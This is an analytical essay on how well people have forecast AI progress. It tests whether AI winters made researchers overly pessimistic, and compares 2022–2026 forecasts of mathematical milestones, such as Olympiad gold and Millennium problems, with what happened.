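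Brundage later checked his own forecasts for 2017, some of which he had based on trends and others on hunches. He made three by extending the trend in AI systems' scores on Atari video games, and all three came true. He also gave a 60–70% chance to each of six other advances, such as a program that could beat people at the difficult game Montezuma's Revenge. At those odds, about four should have happened that year, but only two did. He concluded that he had relied too much on a few optimistic experts and on a sense of which areas were "hot". The best Atari results also used far more computing power than earlier ones, and with equal computing power all three trend forecasts would probably have failed.

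## Whether AI winters taught researchers to expect slow progress

Brundage put too much trust in a few optimistic experts. According to the learned-pessimism hypothesis, researchers who had lived through an AI winter were prone to the opposite mistake. The hypothesis makes four claims:

1. The winters lowered researchers' expectations.
2. Researchers concluded from those years that AI progresses slowly.
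3. They adjusted too little when conditions changed.
4. Their forecast dates were therefore too late, so capabilities arrived early.

The AI winters could have lowered researchers' expectations about funding without changing their forecasts of technical progress. For example, a researcher who lost a grant in 1974 might have become more pessimistic about funding without changing their estimate of when a machine would hold a conversation.

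### How the founders' optimism ended

Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Funders were already losing patience. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and none was about to, and the US government cancelled its translation projects. In 1973 a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. The Pentagon's research agency cut its AI funding around the same time.

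Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed this history for Open Philanthropy, concluded that by the early to mid-1970s most AI researchers had begun to realize how hard human-level intelligence would be to achieve. Afterwards, few of them discussed it as a medium-term prospect.

It's less clear that the winter caused this, because much of the optimism had faded before funding fell. In 1972, the year before Lighthill's report, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI answered a poll about when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Donald Michie, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, published the results in 1973, though AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear who ran the poll. According to *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, nobody chose 5 years, one person chose 10, 16 chose 20, 20 chose 50, and 26 chose more than 50.

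The median answer was therefore 50 years, which AI Impacts notes was longer than in later surveys of researchers. In *Michie and overoptimism* (2015), Grace remarks that the respondents "don't seem especially optimistic", since almost three quarters of their answers could still turn out to be right. The mathematician I. J. Good had also pushed back his forecast before 1973. In 1962 he guessed that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978, but by 1970 his guess was 1994, give or take ten years.

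The downturn of 1966 may already have affected the people who answered in 1972, so their answers aren't reliable evidence of what people expected before the winter. But some well-placed people had doubted the founders much earlier. At a panel discussion in 1961, John McCarthy, who soon afterwards founded Stanford's AI project, told John Pierce of Bell Labs that Pierce's picture of computing was almost completely false, and Pierce replied that he was not at all converted.

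Historians disagree about whether the mid-1970s were a winter. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, called the decade from about 1975 "boomtimes". The computer designer Danny Hillis remembered explosive growth at MIT's AI laboratory when he visited as a first-year student in 1974. By the time he joined it as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, because methods that worked in simple demonstrations had failed on larger tasks. These failures could have lowered researchers' expectations regardless of funding, and they also gave funders a reason to withdraw.

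The term "AI winter" came from researchers who feared a second disappointment. In 1984, investors were putting large sums into expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in a narrow job such as configuring computer orders. Opening a panel discussion that year, Drew McDermott described "deep unease" among researchers with more than about four years in the field, and warned that inflated expectations could bring on an "AI Winter". This is good evidence that veterans expected less than newcomers did. The veterans were right, because although the industry grew to billions of dollars by 1988, many companies couldn't deliver what they had promised, and investors withdrew.

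Muehlhauser thinks the excitement about AI in the 1980s was mainly about useful programs for narrow jobs. If so, its collapse gave researchers little reason to change their forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive.

### Turning slow progress into a date

Researchers can lose hope without coming to expect slow progress. By one account, McCarthy founded the Stanford project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. In 1977 he said it would take five to 500 years, because the field needed conceptual breakthroughs. By giving such a wide range, he was admitting that he didn't know, rather than extending a slow trend. The collection of published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined has only three from individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. Both men extrapolated computing power, which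 had kept growing through the winters.

The economist Robin Hanson did extend a slow trend. He had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, first at Lockheed and then at NASA, and he went back to an AI conference in 2012. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that in the previous twenty years his own area, the use of probability in AI, had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability, without noticeably speeding up. A few others who had been in the field for twenty years roughly agreed. Over the next five years, he asked other experts he met for the same estimate.

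To turn an answer into a date, let *f* be the fraction of the distance covered in twenty years. At a constant speed, the whole distance takes 20/*f* years, so 20/*f* − 20 years remain.

| Respondent | Area | Covered in 20 years | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claire Cardie | Language processing | 20% | 80 |
| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
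| Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Less than 1% | More than 1,980 |

Two respondents said that programs for constraint satisfaction problems, such as drawing up a timetable without clashes, had matched or passed people twenty years earlier. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* puts the median date implied by the whole poll at 2392, the same date Mitchell's answer gives.

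Such distant dates depend on progress continuing at a constant speed. If Mitchell's 5% was right but the speed of progress had been doubling every ten years and kept doubling, the remaining 95% would take about 39 years instead of 380.

In AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, nobody who answered in 2012 or 2013 reported that progress was accelerating, but four people who answered between 2014 and 2016 did. Three of the four told Hanson that the acceleration had begun within the last five years, which fits the start of the deep-learning boom in 2012. Two other respondents thought progress in their areas was slowing down.

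The slow years these experts described mostly fell outside the AI winters. Twenty years before 2012 was 1992, when the second winter was nearly over. If the experts had learned to expect slow progress, they had learned it largely from ordinary years.

AI researchers don't seem to have used such a slow rate when asked directly for a date. Surveys from about the same time put human-level AI thirty or forty years away. *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (Grace, 2015) suggests several reasons for the mismatch. Hanson's sample was small, and the people he talked to may have been inclined to agree with him, since their answers matched his own view. A direct question may also invite an over-optimistic inside view. Researchers may have expected a few fast-moving areas to produce human-level AI, or had reasons to expect progress to accelerate.

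Most of the people who answered Hanson did not answer the surveys, so the comparison is rough. Still, if researchers in general had been anchored to the pace Hanson described, their direct estimates should have been in the centuries.

### How the long-range dates moved

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, has helped run three large surveys of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports on a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports on the other two surveys, of 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. All three surveys asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, though some respondents were instead asked when machines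 would be able to do every occupation.

| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of every task | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| 10% chance of every occupation | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |

The median date for every task moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, a period that included large language models such as GPT-3. Forecasters who had expected that progress would have had no reason to change their dates, however impressive it was, so the small shift is not necessarily a sign of stubbornness.

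The forecast date then moved thirteen years earlier in little more than a year, after the release of ChatGPT. Researchers who still judged AI by its pace in 1988 would be unlikely to have revised their forecasts so much so quickly, though even this revision could have been too small.

A forecaster who adjusts too little each time should keep revising in the same direction, and there are some signs of this. Grace and colleagues note that the median date for general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that volunteers in a 2025 forecasting exercise gave a median of 2030 for machines that beat people at every cognitive task. But these were different people answering different questions, and their milestones may be easier than the one in the AI Impacts surveys, which includes physical work.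 Two revisions in the same direction could also reflect two real surprises rather than adjusting too little.

Repeated surveys of a changing population can't show whether individuals adjusted their forecasts enough. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) resurveyed 49 of the 2016 respondents after three years, which is a much better design for this purpose. But the follow-up took place in 2019, well before the revision that most needs explaining.

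By contrast, of the 18 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. If memories of the winters had made the 2016 dates too late, researchers should have moved them earlier as the evidence came in. The comparison is a little unfair, because the list included tasks that machines could arguably do already, and respondents couldn't answer with a date in the past.

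The wording of a question mattered more than almost anything about the person answering it. In 2023, the median dates for AI doing every task and AI doing every occupation were 69 years apart, though the two achievements sound nearly the same. Half of the respondents received a set of years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. The rest received probabilities and gave years. The median forecast wait until AI could do every task was 34 years in the first group and 17 in the second. The first group may have anchored on the years printed in the question. Because a change of format can double the forecast wait, an AI winter's influence of five or ten years would be very hard to detect.

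### Veterans and newcomers

If the winters caused the pessimism, people who lived through them should give later dates than newcomers. In 2016, Grace and colleagues tested this using the number of years since each respondent had started a PhD, and found no significant effect. They estimated that one standard deviation more seniority lengthened the expected wait by about 10%, but the 95% range was roughly 15% shorter to 42% longer. In 2023 they again found no significant effect of time in the field.

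These results don't rule out a modest veteran effect, partly because the surveys reached so few veterans. The median respondent in 2016 had a career of six years, and the median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for five. Anyone who had worked through the end of the second winter would have had about 25 years in the field by 2016. The surveys therefore mostly compared newcomers with people who had only slightly more experience.

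Most respondents had no memories of an AI winter that could have shaped their forecasts, which is a bigger problem for the hypothesis than the missing effect. They could have picked up their teachers' caution, but in 2016, 67% said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there, and only 10% said it had been slower. These answers suggest that their teachers hadn't persuaded them that AI progress is slow.

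One analysis seems to show a large veteran effect. AI Impacts applied Hanson's method to the 2016 respondents, who had each estimated what fraction of the distance to human-level ability their area had covered since they joined it.

| Time in the area | Respondents | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

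Eight people is a very small sample, and the arithmetic tends to give later dates for veterans. If someone has worked in an area for *T* years and thinks it has covered a fraction *f* of the distance, the method gives *T*/*f* − *T* years to go. If two people both say 20%, but one has worked there for five years and the other for twenty, the method gives 20 more years for the newcomer and 80 for the veteran.

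Accelerating progress would make the veteran's and newcomer's forecasts differ even if both judged the past perfectly. If progress doubled in speed every five years, the veteran's average would include the slow early years, and extrapolating from it would give a wait about 2.1 times as long as the newcomer's. The gap in the data is more than fivefold, so acceleration at this rate would explain only part of it. AI Impacts adds that newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen.

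Researchers with long experience gave much slower estimates of past progress, but experience had no clear effect on the dates people gave when asked directly. If the slow years had anchored veterans' expectations, their direct forecasts should have been later too.

Researchers' region predicted their forecasts far better than their seniority did. In 2016, those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it to take 74. The Asian group gave earlier dates in all three surveys. Grace and colleagues' 2016 figures imply that, after allowing for seniority, citations, gender and question format, the North American group expected a wait 2.9 times as long as the Asian group did, and the European group expected a wait 1.7 times as long.

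Europeans as a group gave earlier dates than North Americans, even though Britain's cuts in the 1970s were among the most severe anywhere. This weakens one possible explanation for the regional differences, that American students learned caution from professors who had been through the winters, while students in China had fewer such professors. Researchers in different regions also differ in many other ways, from their national politics to the areas of AI they work in.

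### Whether the dates were too late

The 1972 poll gives no evidence that AI capabilities arrive earlier than forecast. Machines had not reached adult human level in every area by 1992, when the 20-year forecasts expired, or by 2022, when the 50-year forecasts did. Of the 63 people who gave an answer, 37 had therefore named a date that was too early, and the 26 who said more than 50 years were right.

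Hanson's method produced dates that were much too late, at least for language. In 2016 the computer scientist Henry Kautz told Hanson that language processing had come 10% of the way in twenty years, which at constant speed implies human-level ability in about 2196. By 2023 chatbots were conversing fluently on almost any subject. Kautz was not mainly to blame, because he had also reported a noticeable acceleration in the previous five years, which the constant-speed calculation ignores.

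In robotics, Jeff Legault's estimate of 5% in the same year looks less foolish. Levermore (2023) compared the 2016 survey's forecasts with what had happened since, and likewise judged that progress had been faster than expected in text and coding but slower in robotics and game playing. If the AI winters had left researchers generally pessimistic, their forecast dates should have been too late in all of these areas.

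### Anchoring and its rivals

In their best-known demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that always stopped at 10 or 65. They then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. Staying close to the wheel's number was clearly a mistake, because the number had nothing to do with the question.

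AI's past pace is relevant to its future pace, so a forecaster who stays close to it may simply be taking the outside view. Suppose a field advanced by one unit a year for twenty years and then by three units a year for three years, and it has 60 units to go. The remaining work would take 60 years at the old pace, 20 at the new pace, and about 48 at the average pace over all 23 years. Someone who forecasts 48 years could be anchored to the slow years, or could reasonably doubt that the faster pace will last.

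Pessimistic dates could also come from researchers protecting their reputations in public, or from people underestimating exponential growth. Each explanation implies a prediction that would help distinguish it from the others.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Anchoring on the winters | Veterans give later dates than newcomers who know the same history, even in private |
| Reasonable learning from a poor record | Veterans and well-informed newcomers agree, and their errors fall on both sides |
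| Public caution | The same person gives a later date in public than in private, or gives none |
| Misjudged exponential growth | People who never knew a winter make the same error, and it shrinks when they reason in doublings |

McDermott's 1984 warning shows reasonable learning from experience. The veterans had seen inflated expectations collapse once and correctly expected it to happen again. Relying on that experience would have misled them only if the boom had lasted, much as relying on past rates misled the observers in the student experiment.

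The evidence that researchers were cautious in public is more direct, but it doesn't show what they believed. In June 1972, ten men from AI research and related industries, including Michie, met on Lake Como to discuss the threats that intelligent machines might pose to humanity. They maintained that it was too early to speculate about how their research would affect society. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* argues that this was disingenuous and partly motivated by threats to their funding. In 2005 The New York Times reported that, at the field's low point, some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because they feared looking like wild-eyed dreamers.

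Researchers who worry about their reputations may not publish a date, leaving mostly bolder researchers' predictions in print. In a database of 95 predictions, Armstrong and Sotala found that people most often put AI 15 to 25 years away. The confidential survey of 2016 gave a median of 45 years. If caution made people publish later dates than they believed, the published dates should have been later than the survey's. Because different people gave the two sets of dates, we can learn more from the comparison about who publishes than about whether people change their predictions in public.

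People can misjudge exponential growth without having lived through an AI winter. In 1963, ten years before Lighthill's report, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that people tend to extend the past in a straight line while technology grows exponentially, so their prophecies are usually "far too conservative". Grace raises the possibility that Hanson's respondents thought of steady exponential growth as "no acceleration", in which case Hanson would have misread them by calculating in a straight line. Misjudged exponential growth is consistent with the lack of a clear difference between veterans and newcomers, but it doesn't explain why region matters so much. Neither survey team has tested whether AI researchers give earlier dates when they reason in doublings.

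Hanson is the closest to a direct case of learned pessimism. He worked in AI during the second winter, judged that progress since then had been slow, and concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. But he reached that estimate by an explicit outside-view calculation, and he kept adding other people's reports of acceleration to his post. This looks more like learning from a poor record, and assuming too readily that the pace would stay constant, than like anchoring on a number.

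The loss of the founders' optimism is well documented. The claim that the winters taught researchers to expect slow progress, and that they later failed to revise that expectation, is plausible but mostly unsupported by direct evidence. A proper test would compare the same researchers' private forecasts from before and after a winter. Muehlhauser knew of no survey of expert opinion on human-level AI between 1972 and 2005, a period that covers both winters.

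## Forecasts of mathematical milestones, 2022 to 2026

Between 2022 and 2026, several groups of forecasters recorded dates and probabilities for what AI would achieve in mathematics. The outcomes are unusually clear because a computer can check a proof line by line. Many of the forecasters also explained their reasoning at the time, so historians don't have to reconstruct their expectations from memory, as they often do for the AI winters.

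### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons. They worked through four stages, revising their forecasts and written arguments in teams (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The organizers rewarded both accuracy and good arguments. The participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

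Superforecasters and domain experts predicted when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which gifted secondary-school students try to solve six hard problems. The median superforecaster predicted 2035, and the median domain expert predicted 2030. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both scored high enough for gold, about ten years earlier than the first forecast and five years earlier than the second.

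Participants also predicted scores on three *benchmarks*, standard sets of test questions for AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
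| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

If these outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about one in 500. But a better language model is likely to improve on all four tests at once, so the tournament's AI results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If the four outcomes always happened together or not at all, the chance could be as high as 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.

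The participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not cautious about all technology. On the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. These questions were easy for the algorithms because many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

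### Odds on a Millennium problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, known as the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting panel, called LEAP, that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025. Its 339 computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists answer forecasting questions every month, alongside a group of superforecasters.

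In August and September 2025, LEAP's experts estimated how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Estimates for 2030 varied widely, with a quarter of the experts giving at least 50% and another quarter giving 10% or less.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped to write the panel's first paper, explains his own answers in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He started with the rule that a problem would count as solved only when the Clay Institute said so. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. Mayland gave only a 2% chance that a problem would count as solved by the end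 of 2027, because the proof would have had to be published by the end of 2025. The Poincaré conjecture had taken about seven years to get from publication to prize.

Mayland then looked for a base rate. One solution since 2000 suggests a rate of one every 25 years, but most of the problems are far older than the prize. He estimated their average age at about a century and called one solution in that time "not exactly rapid progress".

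His final forecast was still much higher than that rate implies. The biggest influence was an early 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland also expected very powerful AI by 2040, and suspected that problems that are hard for people might be easy for machines. After imagining how he might be wrong, he decided he was more likely to have underestimated progress than overestimated it.

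| Forecast, from September 2025 | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate of one solution a century | 2% | 5% | 14% | About 2095 |
| Constant rate of one every 25 years | 9% | 19% | 46% | About 2043 |
| Median expert | 10% | 20% | 60% | About 2038 |
| Mayland | 2% | 40% | 80% | About 2033 |

The dates in the last column for Mayland and the median expert assume that their probabilities rise steadily between 2030 and 2040. The median expert's answers imply an even chance of a proof by about 2036, allowing two years for the prize rules.

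A rate of one solution a century is probably too slow even for mathematicians working without AI. The Clay Institute chose problems that were still unsolved in 2000, so none of them could have been solved in the decades before. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than 350 years, but Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, so it could not be on the list.

The prize rules also make the panel's 20% hard to interpret. An expert might have answered 20% by giving AI a 50% chance of producing a proof by 2028 and the institute a 40% chance of recognizing it by 2030. LEAP reports that many people with low forecasts cited the two-year wait. But the median expert gave 10% for 2027, even though recognition by then required a proof within four months of the survey. Someone who had applied the rule would have been very unlikely to give such a high figure. Many of the experts were probably forecasting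 the proof itself rather than its recognition, and thought a proof by 2030 unlikely.

### Navier–Stokes and Riemann

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium problem asks whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can "blow up", with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that such a flow can blow up.

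OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found the proof. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, so they set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. Nearly 100 agents, copies of the model that worked together and exchanged messages, solved a related problem about frictionless fluids in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes. About 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first ones started, and another model took 17 more hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

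The rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. With the help of several AI models, they had proved that a frictionless fluid can blow up when an outside force acts on it, but they had not solved Navier–Stokes. They announced their proof a few hours before OpenAI published. On 20 November they released a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's, with no outside force.

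On the same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, a Millennium problem dating from 1859, concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that two independently written checking programs had accepted it by the next day.

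Few forecasters expected either result so soon. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) shows a median forecast of December 2035 for AI solving a Millennium problem on its own, though only 17 people had answered and the question also required publication in a journal. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

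After OpenAI's result, LEAP's superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. If they answered about three months before that deadline, their forecast equals roughly 34% a year. They no longer assumed anything like one solution a century, but their new forecast still made the Riemann proof unlikely in 2026.

The panel's original question is still open, because the Clay Institute can't recognize the Navier–Stokes solution before September 2028. If recognition takes seven years, as it did for the Poincaré conjecture, it will come in 2033. The answer for 2030 could be "no", even though AI produced the mathematics in 2026.

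### What brought the dates forward

For Navier–Stokes, the evidence best supports an unexpected method as the explanation. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that most experts write the equations without an outside force because they had assumed it made no difference to whether a fluid could blow up. Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, realized that including the force might be a way to approach the problem.

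Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains how they combined infinitely many "layers", each a well-behaved solution by itself, into a flow that blew up. The combined force was too rough to satisfy the prize's conditions, and the remaining step was to make it smooth. Both OpenAI's agents and the Buckmaster–Alpöge team relied heavily on this work.

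Panel members with high forecasts had mostly been watching a different method. They cited Hassabis's statement, and Physics World's *Neural networks discover unstable singularities in fluid systems* (2025) describes how the research linked to DeepMind used neural networks to search for places where a flow might blow up. Hassabis had allowed a year to a year and a half from January 2025. This was too optimistic as a project schedule for DeepMind, since the problem was still open in July 2026, but as a forecast of when anyone would solve the problem, it was off by only about two months.

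The successful method was unfamiliar but not secret. Martínez-Zoroa introduced its main techniques in a 2021 dissertation, and by 2023 the pair had used them to construct a blow-up for a frictionless fluid. A forecaster might have learned of the method by asking the right specialist, much as Rivest could have learned of a faster way to factor RSA-129.

The Riemann proof also depended on a new method, which Alpöge describes as a descendant of an argument the mathematician Stepanov used on a simpler version of the problem. Alpöge guided Claude towards combining two ideas from a toy example, and Claude then extended them in ways that astonished him. The one public sign of progress had come about three months earlier, when Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had raised the proven minimum share of the function's relevant zeros that obey it from 41.6%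 to 67.2%.

The case for an unexpected method is weaker for Olympiad gold. Metz, in *OpenAI says it solved Navier–Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, traces recent progress to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. AI companies began to use it heavily around 2024, after the tournament had closed. It suits mathematics because a computer can check whether an answer is right. But researchers already knew the technique in 2022 and had used it in AlphaGo, and there is no evidence that the tournament's forecasters had dismissed it.

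Parallel attempts probably made little difference to the date of the Navier–Stokes solution. If OpenAI had never tried, Buckmaster and Alpöge might have been first with their November result. In that case, OpenAI's attempt brought the solution forward by about ten weeks, while the median expert's forecast was about ten years too late. The ten weeks are a rough guess, because OpenAI's proof may have helped the pair or made them hurry.

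The attempts were also highly correlated. OpenAI began because of a rumour about its rivals, and both teams built on the same two mathematicians' work. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI benefited from his use of its products. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication, but can't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

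OpenAI ran parallel attempts inside its own project too. It told some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to find one that doesn't, and it encouraged groups to try different approaches. Later it shared the most useful ideas among the groups. Sharing made the attempts less independent but probably gave each a better chance of success.

The Olympiad happens only once a year, so any system that became good enough for gold between the summers of 2024 and 2025 would have had its first chance in July 2025. Two companies reached gold that month, but the shared timing is only weak evidence that neither was essential. DeepMind's systems had missed gold by one point in 2024, and with one more point the capability would have arrived a year earlier.

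Computing power clearly mattered for Navier–Stokes. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, put the cost at several million dollars. The frictionless problem took about 5,000 agent-hours. Navier–Stokes would have taken 880,000 if all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, but many joined later, so the actual total was lower. OpenAI was also using a model far better than its previous ones, and switched to an improved version partway through. Its account doesn't show how much the extra computing and the better model each contributed.

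There is some evidence that the tournament's superforecasters expected too little growth in computing. Hadshar fed some of their answers into a model by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when the computing needed for "transformative" AI will become affordable. The model gave about a 3% chance that this would happen by 2030, compared with about 8% in Cotra's own 2020 forecast. The superforecasters were therefore more cautious than one specialist, but the comparison doesn't show that their caution caused their error about the Olympiad.

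Only one of these causes, slow base rates, appears in the forecasters' own explanations. LEAP found that many panel members with low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems in 25 years. Those with high forecasts mostly ignored this record or argued that AI had made it irrelevant. Some panel members with low forecasts also thought that language models could only recombine known techniques, and that solving a Millennium problem would need an entirely new kind of AI.

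### A more accurate set of forecasts

A survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, produced much better forecasts. At about the start of 2025, it asked people to predict where AI would stand at the end of the year, and 421 took part. Epoch AI compared their median answers on five benchmarks with the results:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
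| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exact. Progress was faster than forecast on two of the other three and slower on the third. If forecasters always gave too little weight to new methods and computing power, all five results should have been well above the forecasts.

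The forecasters were looking only one year ahead, while the tournament's participants were looking almost three. If a score rises by 20 points a year and a forecaster expects 15, the forecast is 5 points too low after one year and 15 too low after three. Forecasts of Olympiad gold also improved as the date approached. In early 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was April 2026, nine months after the first gold, even though the question covered only open-source systems.

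Short-term forecasts can still be inaccurate. The same 421 people expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. LEAP's superforecasters were forecasting over an even shorter period when they gave another Millennium problem a 10% chance of being solved.

Extending trends seems to have helped with the benchmarks. Epoch AI read some participants' explanations and found that those who guessed too low on Cybench had often ignored the trend and argued that the test was hard. They had also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might look dangerous. For revenue, many participants did extend a trend and expected it to double or triple, but growth sped up and revenue grew almost fivefold.

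Some participants also knew about recent progress on FrontierMath. OpenAI's o3 had raised the best score from 2% to 24% at about the time the survey opened, and AI Digest later updated the figures it showed participants. Anyone who knew about o3 had to predict a further rise of only 17 points. No similar score exists for the Riemann hypothesis. The share of zeros known to obey it had risen to 67.2%, but nobody could have used that figure to predict when a full proof would come.

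The choice of forecasters may have mattered too. AI Digest recruited people mainly through social media and its newsletter. Most had some experience of AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. That could have made the group more likely than most to predict fast progress. But within the group, those who expected such machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later.

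The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a forecasting exercise from 2021 to 2023 that is better evidence, because different groups predicted the same benchmarks. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus judged the chances best. Superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most, and still underestimated it in the second year, when machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved. The 2022 tournament fits this pattern, since its domain experts gave all four AI outcomes higher probabilities than its superforecasters did. On the Millennium question, though, LEAP's experts and superforecasters both gave a probability of about 20% by 2030.

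The short horizon and an available trend probably explain most of AI Digest's better results, because the same people did well on FrontierMath and badly on revenue, and the choice of forecasters can't explain that difference. That choice may still have raised all their forecasts, but nobody tested this by giving the same questions to a more sceptical group.

### What one result can show about a 20% forecast

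Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance happen one time in five, so if the Clay Institute recognizes an AI solution by 2030, that will not prove the median expert wrong.

If the event happened, it would still be some evidence for Mayland's forecast. He gave it 40%, twice the median expert's figure, so the evidence would favour his forecast by two to one. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally credible should then think Mayland's about 67% likely to be the better one. Olympiad gold is stronger evidence against the superforecasters of 2022, who gave it a 2.3% chance. It favours the domain experts' forecast of 8.6% over theirs by almost four to one, and would favour a forecast of 50% over theirs by about 22 to one.

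Testing 20% forecasts properly requires many of them. Out of 20 unrelated events with a 20% chance each, about four should happen, and there is about a 3% chance that eight or more will. Navier–Stokes and Riemann wouldn't count as two unrelated events, because AI models from the same few months solved both problems and Alpöge worked on both.

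## Capabilities that arrived later than forecast

The capability predicted in the most famous forecast of the 1950s arrived later than expected, even though many groups were working on the problem and computers were improving quickly. In contrast, AI won Olympiad gold and solved two Millennium problems sooner than most forecasters of the 2020s had expected.

### Chess, 1957 to 1997

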